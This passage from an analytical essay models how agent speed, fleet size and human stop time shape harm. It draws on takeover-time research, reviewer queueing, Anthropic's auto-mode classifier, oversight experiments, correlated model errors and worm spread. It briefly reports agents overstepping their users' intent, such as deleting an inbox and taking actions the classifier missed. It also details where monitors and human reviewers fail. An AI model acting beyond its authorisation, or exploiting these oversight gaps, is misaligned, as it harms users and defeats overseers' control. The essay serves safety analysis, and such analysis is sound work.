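| Distance covered while the driver reacts | Harmful actions before anyone stops the agent (r × T) | In proportion for both |
| Braking distance | Actions still in a queue when the agent stops | With the square for cars, in proportion for agents |
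| Energy of the impact | None | With the square for cars, not at all for agents |
| Risk of death, once it nears 100% | Damage, once it reaches the stock at risk (S) | Hardly at all for either |

Reaction distance applies to agents almost exactly. The main difference is the length of the delay. The 1.5-second figure is for a driver who is watching the road with a foot near the brake. A driver who has handed control to automation may well need longer, and the person responsible for an agent may not be looking at it at all.

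Braking carries over less well, because an agent has no momentum. Some of its actions may still take effect after it stops, for example if a bank holds each payment for a minute before sending it. An agent that makes ten payments a second would leave 600 in the queue, and one that makes twenty would leave 1,200. The queue grows in proportion to the agent's speed, and the bank may be able to cancel it, whereas a car's momentum can't be cancelled.

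Impact energy doesn't carry over to agents. A wrong deletion does the same damage whether the agent issues it a millisecond or an hour after the previous one. The closest parallel is overload, where a server that can handle ten requests a second crashes at a thousand. Speed itself does the damage then, but only above the server's capacity, and there is no reason to expect the damage to rise with the fourth power of speed.

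Speed can also make crashes more likely by giving drivers less time to notice each hazard. An agent running on faster chips gets the same information and makes the same decisions sooner, so the chance of a fault in each action need not change. That chance may well rise if the developer gained the speed by cutting reasoning or checks.

We therefore can't apply the exponent of 4 for fatal crashes to agents. It would imply that an agent working twice as fast does sixteen times as much harm per task, while under the basic model it does only twice as much. An agent could have a high exponent for other reasons, such as a limit on how many actions people can undo, but someone would have to show that those reasons apply.

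Slowing agents is more promising than slowing cars in one respect, because drivers only partly obey speed limits. In South Australia, lowering the limit by 10 km/h reduced average speed by less than 4 km/h. A software throttle can hold an agent to exactly ten actions a second, provided the agent can't get around it.

### Speed limits for coding agents

Some software developers already compare using coding agents to driving. In *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026), software architect Chris Richardson argues that teams should decide how fast to let an agent write code instead of accepting whatever speed it can manage. He is mainly worried about *cognitive debt*, the growing gap between what a system does and what its team understands about it. An agent that writes code faster than the team can read it leaves them with code that nobody understands.

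This version of the analogy depends on the agent outpacing the people who check its work, which is the part of the road research that carries over. It doesn't depend on impact energy.

Parts of the German Autobahn have no posted speed limit, which makes it an obvious counterexample. Richardson replies that its design makes high speed safer. The road has suitable surfaces, banking and guardrails, drivers need demanding licences, and cars must pass regular inspections. Stretches without a limit can also get one when conditions worsen. Even where there is no limit, drivers must adjust their speed to traffic and weather, and exceeding the advisory 130 km/h can count against them in a liability claim after a crash.

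Formula 1 cars go even faster, but their professional drivers rehearse on simulators, have teams monitoring data from the car, and race on only about two dozen circuits, which they know intimately. Richardson accepts that this makes their speed safer but rejects Formula 1 as a model for software development, because writing software involves novelty, and a company whose application held no surprises would do better to buy one than to build it.

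He therefore suggests a different speed for each part of a program. The central business logic is a 25 mph zone, where people should understand each change. Code that connects one system to another is usually open road, especially if it is easy to test and its mistakes can't spread. Developers can move faster on a throwaway prototype than on a system that a company will depend on for years.

The essay contains no measurements, so a team can't use it to estimate how much harm a given limit would prevent. Its advice is still sensible, because the same number of bad changes does more damage in some parts of a program than in others. Richardson also points out that a team may lose very little by setting a limit. If an agent already produces changes faster than a company's release process can handle them, generating code even faster leads to fewer successful releases.

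Freeways such as the Autobahn are the safest roads, but freeways also have the highest exponents, so driving more slowly on them would prevent a large share of the deaths that still occur there. Similarly, backups and restricted access make a fast agent less dangerous, but its speed still matters.

### Waymo and the freeways

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways but let them continue on city streets. The ban might seem to follow from the research above, since extra speed does the most harm on freeways.

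The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave a different reason. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, its spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working. The order took effect on November 11.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two incidents just before the ban. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

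Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and began to restart them in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). After the November incidents, it recalled 4,488 cars and still had no final fix by November 28 (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

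The cars' speed made their failure to recognise a closed lane more dangerous, but didn't cause it. Driving more slowly would have given workers more time to get out of the way and made any collision less deadly.

The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. It restricted where the cars can drive instead of lowering their speed limit, despite Waymo's overall safety record, which the company says includes 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The equivalent for a software agent would be to remove its access to the one system where it keeps making the same mistake, and let it run at full speed everywhere else.

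## How fast people can notice, judge and stop an agent

Road researchers can assume that the driver is in the car, whereas the person responsible for an agent may be in a meeting, asleep, or watching closely but unable to tell that anything is wrong. Stop time (T) can therefore range from under a second to a whole weekend. The basic harm formula assumes that T stays the same when agents speed up, but T often changes when people have to review what the agents do.

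### The parts of stop time

If an agent starts sending refunds to the wrong customers, someone has to notice the odd refunds, work out what is causing them, decide whether to stop the agent, and give the command. The command then has to take effect. For example, one agent's owner could see it deleting an inbox but couldn't use a phone to stop it.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually time several of these parts together. They can record when a driver's foot touches the brake, but not when the driver understood the danger.

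People respond fastest when they have almost nothing to understand or decide, as when they press a button because a light has come on. In the 19th century, Francis Galton measured such reactions at under 190 milliseconds in young people. Recent large studies have found slower reactions, partly because computers add delays, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015).

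Cars that drive themselves until they need help are a closer match to agents. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, that measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The average times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). At the fast end, people took 0.87 seconds to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown.

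That group was probably slow because it had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review in which drivers who had three seconds to take over needed 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers who had seven seconds needed 3.04. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how long people think they have, and someone who gets a notification from an agent that doesn't sound urgent may think they have plenty of time.

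People also took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else, when the warning made no sound or vibration, and when they hadn't faced a takeover before. Many people who supervise agents are in this position. They are doing other work on the same screen and may never have had to stop a serious fault before.

Average response times understate how long it can take to stop an agent, because a few people are much slower than the rest. Some of the extra time comes after the person has responded. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, and the slowest took 5.55. Regaining control of the car took another 3.89 seconds on average and up to 21.2. A company that timed only how quickly its staff pressed "stop" could miss more than half of the delay.

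Reacting quickly also doesn't help if the warning comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver with the average takeover time would have responded about two seconds after the car had left its lane.

### From seconds to minutes

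Understanding a fault can take far longer than reacting to it. Designers of nuclear power plants commonly assume that operators will do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems must keep the plant safe until then. Some rules let designers assume a shorter delay for simple actions. Designers make these assumptions even with operators who have years of training, sit in the control room and have alarms.

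Watching for a rare fault without an alarm is harder still. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about one in six of these double jumps during the first half hour and about one in four after that. When an agent's supervisor misses a sign of trouble, the stop time extends at least until the next sign.

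The table shows how many actions an agent could take in each of these times.

| Response | Time | Actions at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button when a light comes on | About 0.2 s | 2 |
| Braking at a conspicuous stop sign | 0.87 s | 9 |
| Taking over a self-driving car, average of studies | 2.72 s | 27 |
| Taking over with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s | 198 |
| Responding to a nuclear accident, as designers allow | 30 min | 18,000 |

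Reacting faster helps little unless the person already knows what is wrong. If an agent takes ten actions per second, halving the average driver's takeover time would prevent about 14 actions, while shortening a 30-minute diagnosis by one minute would prevent 600.

### The reviewer as a queue

In the cases so far, each person had only one thing to respond to. Someone who reviews flagged actions from a group of agents may need one minute to judge each action but take ten minutes to get to it because other actions are ahead of it.

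Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the people who check AI work as a queue. If requests arrive at random and review times vary in a standard way (many short ones and a few long ones), the average time from a request to a decision is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour and receives 30, the average delay is two minutes. If 54 arrive, the average delay is ten minutes. The reviewer still has some free time, but requests sometimes arrive in clumps, and with so little slack, each clump takes a long time to clear.

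Suppose that the agents keep working while their flagged actions wait, and that faster agents produce proportionally more flags. Going from 30 flags an hour to 54 then means running the agents 1.8 times as fast. The stop time rises fivefold and the agents act 1.8 times as fast, so each incident does nine times as much damage. Incidents also begin 1.8 times as often, so harm per hour rises about sixteenfold. With a fixed stop time, it would have risen only 3.2-fold.

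| Flags an hour (capacity 60) | Average delay | Exponent for harm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| 45 | 4 minutes | 5 |
| 54 | 10 minutes | 11 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 21 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 61 |

Each exponent applies to small increases in speed from its starting point. At 54 flags an hour, making the agents 1% faster raises the delay by about 9% and harm per hour by about 11%. At 60 or more flags an hour, the queue and the delay keep growing for as long as the agents run.

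These exponents are upper limits in practice, because the queue is rarely the whole stop time. If stopping the agent also takes a fixed five minutes, going from 30 flags an hour to 54 raises T from 7 minutes to 15, about double rather than fivefold. The delays are also long-run averages, and at 59 flags an hour the queue would take days to build up to a one-hour delay.

If each agent instead waits for approval, a long queue delays the work but allows no extra harm. The queue's length is also limited, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. The danger is that the people waiting for the work get tired of the delay and switch the approvals off.

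The delay also depends on how much review times vary. At 54 requests an hour, nine of the ten minutes are spent waiting. If every review took exactly one minute, the wait would be only 4.5 minutes. If most took a few seconds and a few took very long, with the same average, it could easily be 45 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI to make review times more like the second case, because most drafts look fine and need only a quick check, while missed errors need long repairs later. The queue can then grow even if the team spends less time on the average task.

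Their model also implies that busy reviewers should check less. Each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so as the queue grows, reviewers should approve more drafts that look fairly safe and spend less time on the rest. This result is mathematical and does not come from observing real reviewers, but it suggests that a short queue is weak evidence of good oversight, because reviewers may be keeping up by no longer checking properly.

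Adding reviewers helps, but how many are needed depends on which actions agents must refer to them. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, therefore treats the referral rule and the staffing level as one decision. Under SARC, the designer can add staff, refer fewer actions, block that type of action, or refuse any action nobody has approved once requests reach the reviewers' capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. The system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more people if the load exceeded that limit.

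If agents' output keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't, the reviewers will eventually be unable to check everything, however they order the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that the share of work that reaches a reviewer must then shrink as fast as the total grows. If output doubled every year, the share that the same team could review would halve every year.

### How people oversee agents now

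Anthropic's February 2026 study, which showed experienced users of Claude Code moving from approving actions to interrupting, also covers other agents built with Claude. People appear to be less involved when these agents do harder tasks. The study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Both percentages are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

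Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These stops don't require a person to react, but they only work for faults the agent recognises, so an agent that is confidently deleting the wrong records has no reason to ask.

Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because these would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but it also has some evidence. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

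The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, users were right to accept them. To measure approval fatigue, we would need to know how many of the dangerous requests they accepted, which the figure doesn't show.

Auto mode uses a classifier for most of these decisions. A quick first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower second check reconsiders anything the first one flags. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If an agent made 600 harmless requests an hour and each review took a minute, reviewing them all would take ten full-time people. The classifier would wrongly block only two or three of those requests, and some of these would never reach a person because the agent usually looks for another way to do the task.

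Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports similar figures. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

Anthropic's full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. Its first check alone missed only 6.6% but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With just 52 examples, the full classifier's true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

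In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off permission requests entirely, but arguably worse for people who check each one carefully. Experiments are needed to measure how many people check carefully and how much they catch.

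### Testing the work and missing the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a *silent defect* in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

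Participants fixed the silent defect in just 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%. Yet in 65 of the 71, they did at least some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. The researchers traced where the rest went wrong:

- in 40 attempts, participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements
- in 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect
- in 30, they recognised the defect from that evidence
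- in 26, they fixed it (two more fixes came from less targeted checking)

In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. More testing helped only if participants thought of a test that would expose the error, and five times they ran such a test but misread the result.

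Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. Those who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, it would make reliable agents harder to oversee, because their faults nearly always come after a long run of correct work.

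These were short exercises with planted defects, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% average is a poor guide to how often people miss faults in real work. The finding that people can work hard at checking and still miss the fault is more likely to apply there.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied a different kind of hidden fault called *dark patterns*, which are website designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings of it. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

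Supervised tasks generally went better. Participants avoided the ticked box 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the human, because supervised use of Operator was compared only with people working alone and not with Operator working alone. Operator had done well without a supervisor in an earlier test, avoiding 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopping to ask for confirmation at the other five. Supervised participants did worst on those five, where Operator had left the decision to the user, and avoided them at rates from 25% to 82%.

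Supervisors also noticed dark patterns less often, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks, against 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, or only at the tab it opened. The difference is small, and so was the study, but the result fits the coding experiment, where participants checked what the agent showed them and missed what it had left out.

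### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures will get worse with time. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can evaluate them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as approving any plan that reads well or any code that passes its tests. Because the agent now does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes.

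They also suggest that training could create a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even harder.

The first half of this argument has good support. Participants in the coding experiment relied on these shortcuts, and psychologists have documented since at least the 1980s that automation leaves people less ready to take over. The evidence that agents erode skill over time is weaker because it comes mostly from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

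Some of the newer evidence points the other way. Anthropic's experienced users interrupted agents more often than newer ones. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at finding silent defects, and the group's success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. A laboratory experiment with 36 people can't rule out that oversight declines slowly over years, but it suggests that feedback can improve oversight within an hour.

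Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They partly accept that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that an explanation can itself be wrong or lead people to stop checking.

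Their remedies include regular breaks, practice without AI, and reviewing a finished batch of changes at once instead of approving each step. They also suggest, as does *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This seems especially worthwhile because it measures how many faults get past the reviewer, which approval rates and queue lengths can't show.

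### Who benefits from a slower agent

If someone is watching an agent and can judge what they see, slowing the agent down reduces the damage it does before they can stop it.

Slowing the agents helps most when the reviewer can judge each action but has too many to judge. Slowing them so that flags fall from 54 an hour to 30 cuts the delay from ten minutes to two and harm per task by about 89%, but it also cuts the agents' output by 44%. Few other changes to speed would prevent so much harm for the output lost, and the benefit disappears if the reviewer wasn't busy to begin with.

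When a supervisor is away, whether an agent's speed affects the damage depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose the supervisor takes an hour for lunch while an agent wrongly changes every record it processes. If there are 3,000 records, the agent finishes in five minutes at ten records a second and in fifty minutes at one a second, so the supervisor returns to 3,000 wrong records in both cases. If there are 100,000, the slower agent will have damaged only a tenth as many as the faster one by the end of lunch.

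Slowing the agent helps very little when the person can't see the fault. Participants in the coding experiment decided when to hand in their work, so the agent's speed didn't stop them from finding the defects. A slower agent would have given them the same wrong code later. They needed a better test or more knowledge of Python. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, while beginners fixed only 17%.

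Slowing an agent can backfire if its supervisor gets bored. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. If halving an agent's speed doubles the time before anyone looks at its work, each incident does as much damage as before. Liang and colleagues found a similar limit in cars. Drivers benefit from extra warning time up to a point, but very early warnings can seem like false alarms.

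### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar. These requirements cover noticing a problem, judging it and stopping the system, but they set no time limit for any of these steps. Oversight only has to be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

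*SARC* interprets the requirement for effective oversight to mean that someone must be available when an agent refers a decision. Under that interpretation, a company whose review queue keeps growing would struggle to show that it complies, even if it formally has a human in the loop.

The law also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The coding experiment gives another reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since participants knew the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects.

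Many agents may fall outside the rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. A coding agent with the password to a company's live database could do enormous damage without falling into either group. The EU has also delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

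## Copies that fail together, faults that spread, and actions that cannot be undone

Most examples so far have involved one faulty agent and one person trying to stop it. A company that runs a hundred copies of an agent also has to worry that all of them will fail in the same way, or that one failing copy will make the others fail.

### The same average with worse extremes

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day. Now suppose they have a *shared fault*, a single cause, such as a bad model update, that makes them all fail together. The average is still one a day, but no agents fail on about 99 days out of 100, and all 100 fail on the remaining day.

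Doubling the number of agents doubles the average number of failures whether the agents fail independently or share a fault, so the exponent for N is 1 if every failure does the same harm. The shared fault only makes the failures happen together. It causes all 100 agents to fail at once three or four times a year, whereas the chance that ten or more independent agents fail on a given day is less than one in a million.

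A shared fault raises the expected damage if agents that fail together do more damage than the same number failing separately. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and damage grows with the square of the number that fail together, so one failure does 1 unit of damage, two do 4 and a hundred do 10,000. The expected damage per day is about 2 units if the agents fail independently and 100 units if a shared fault makes them all fail at once.

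Repairs can produce something close to this square law. Suppose one engineer needs an hour to fix each agent, and each agent keeps doing damage until it is fixed. Then 100 failures that don't overlap add up to 100 hours of damage. If the same 100 agents fail together, the last one is fixed only after 100 hours, and the total is 5,050 hours. But a shared fault may take less work to repair than 100 unrelated ones if withdrawing a bad update fixes every copy at once.

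A shared fault can even reduce the expected damage. Suppose all 100 agents work on the same database, and any failing agent destroys it. The database would be destroyed on 63% of days if the agents failed independently, but on only 1% if a shared fault made them fail together.

So the fact that many agents depend on one model doesn't by itself show that there is a danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar point about hiring and lending, where critics worry that every firm will rely on the same algorithm. They conclude that this is less of a problem than critics suppose, though they accept that some objections have merit. Their conclusion doesn't settle the question for agents, because unfair rejections are a different kind of harm from deleted records. But it suggests that we should ask how the damage adds up before assuming that uniformity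 is dangerous.

### A risk that more agents don't dilute

Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet in which each agent's harm comes partly from its own mistakes and partly from a common shock that hits every agent built on the same model. They prove that as the fleet grows, the agents' own mistakes average out but the common shock does not.

Suppose each agent's own mistakes cost an average of $10 a day, and each day there is a 0.5% chance of a bad update that costs another $1,000 per agent. The average daily cost is then $15 per agent. But on the worst 1% of days, the average approaches $510 per agent as the fleet grows, because half of those days include the bad update. Without the update risk, it would approach $10.

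The proof assumes that the agents' own mistakes are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the shock happens either at full size or not at all. The shock must also be at least as rare as the bad days in question, which here means a chance of 1% or less. These simplifications are reasonable. The bigger limitation is that the theorem takes the shock's existence as given, and Nagaraj and Lee leave its likelihood and size for others to measure.

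The paper's claim that a fleet on a shared model earns "essentially no diversification credit" is also slightly overstated. In its simulation, the tail loss per agent in such a fleet levelled off at about 0.35 times that of a single agent, though this was still about five times as high as in a fleet of independent agents.

All these figures are per agent, so total harm on a bad day grows in proportion to N. The theorem therefore shows why adding agents doesn't make a fleet safer, but it doesn't imply that harm rises faster than the number of agents.

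An attacker can supply that reason. If one trick works on every copy, attackers gain more from a larger fleet for the same effort, so it may attract more attacks. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the risk per agent rises with the size of the fleet, so total harm rises faster than the number of agents. This result depends on larger fleets taking no more effort to attack, which may not hold if larger companies defend themselves better.

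### How often different models make the same mistake

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many agents depend on any single model. This helps only to the extent that different models fail in different ways, and researchers have found that their failures overlap a lot.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

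Models' errors can overlap more in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the models are worth

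k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models like them could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

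Some of those shared errors may be reasonable answers, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and people disagreed about many of the items. But human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure, so the models do seem more alike than people are.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended questions, including maths and coding, all 67 failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, perhaps because guessing sometimes works.

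Many companies use one model to check another, and choose a checker from a different developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by having pairs of models judge the same claims, reading each judgment from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim in 8.9% of cases, almost as often as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With a second way of reading the judgments, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

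How often two checkers miss the same error depends on how often each one misses errors and how correlated their mistakes are. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, both miss 0.5% if their mistakes are independent, and 5% if the first also misses every error the second misses. A more accurate checker from the same family may therefore catch more errors than a less accurate one from a different family.

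The evidence from programming is more encouraging. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might have prevented them.

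Similar behaviour among models is useful when the models are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that prices in a simulated market stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But when every model read the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. More capable models also behaved more alike, though this finding rests on only seven models.

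These studies mostly gave the models the same task at the same time. A company's agents usually work on different tasks, so even if they share a weakness, they may run into it on different days. A bad update, an outage or an attacker can still make them fail together. Using models from several developers protects well against bad updates and outages, because one developer's update doesn't change another's model. It protects less well against a misleading instruction sent to every agent.

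### When one failure causes others

Faults can also pass from agent to agent, for example if one writes false information into a file that others rely on. The *branching ratio* (β) is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If β is less than one, a single fault leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − β) failures in total. If β is more than one, failures can multiply until few unaffected agents are left.

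Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result about random networks to calculate how far a fault spreads. If each agent interacts with c others on average, and a fault has probability q of passing between any two that interact, then β = c × q. The table shows the consequences for a very large fleet.

| Branching ratio | Result of one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 failures on average |
| 0.9 | 10 failures on average |
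| 1.1 | 18% chance of a large outbreak, which reaches 18% of agents |
| 1.5 | 58% chance of a large outbreak, which reaches 58% of agents |
| 2 | 80% chance of a large outbreak, which reaches 80% of agents |

Adding agents doesn't change β if each agent still deals with the same number of others. But suppose all the agents share one message channel, and a fault has a 0.1% chance of passing between any two of them. With 800 agents, β is 0.8 and one fault leads to about five failures on average. With 1,600 agents, β is 1.6 and the average is about 660, more than a hundred times as many. The larger fleet also has twice as many agents that can start a fault.

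Speed can push β past one in the same way. Suppose a compromised agent sends one message a minute to other agents, each message has a 1% chance of compromising its reader, and staff isolate the agent after an hour. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.6 others on average, so β is 0.6 and an outbreak that starts with one agent averages 2.5 compromised agents in total, including the first. At two messages a minute, β is 1.2 and the fault can spread through the fleet. If each agent could send only 60 messages in total, β would stay at 0.6 however fast the agent sent them.

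Splitting the fleet into isolated groups also helps, because a fault that starts in one group can't spread to the others. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this protects better against accidents than against attackers, who may be able to start an outbreak in every group at once.

### Slammer

The best-measured example of fast spread is Slammer, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) released in January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The paper lists 74,856 infected addresses, but the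 true number was probably higher.

This growth rate follows fairly directly from how fast each copy of the worm acted. Each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and about 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable. A copy would therefore find a new vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies would double in about ten seconds, close to what the researchers measured.

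An earlier worm called Code Red tried only about six addresses a second, according to the slides for *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, and its numbers doubled every 37 minutes. (The same calculation predicts 23 minutes for Code Red, so it is only a rough guide.)

When a fault spreads exponentially, the harm it does in a fixed period grows exponentially with its speed. Starting from one machine and doubling every 8.5 seconds, the Slammer worm would infect about 130 machines in a minute. A worm twice as fast would infect nearly 18,000, because doubling the growth rate squares the number of copies.

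Over a longer period, the same doubling of speed would have made almost no difference. Many sites began to block the worm within an hour, which was quick by human standards, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Halving its speed wouldn't have saved those machines either. To take a full hour to infect them, the worm's numbers would have had to double every 3.7 minutes, about 26 times more slowly than they did. A limit on speed may therefore achieve nothing against exponential spread unless it is severe enough to give people time to respond.

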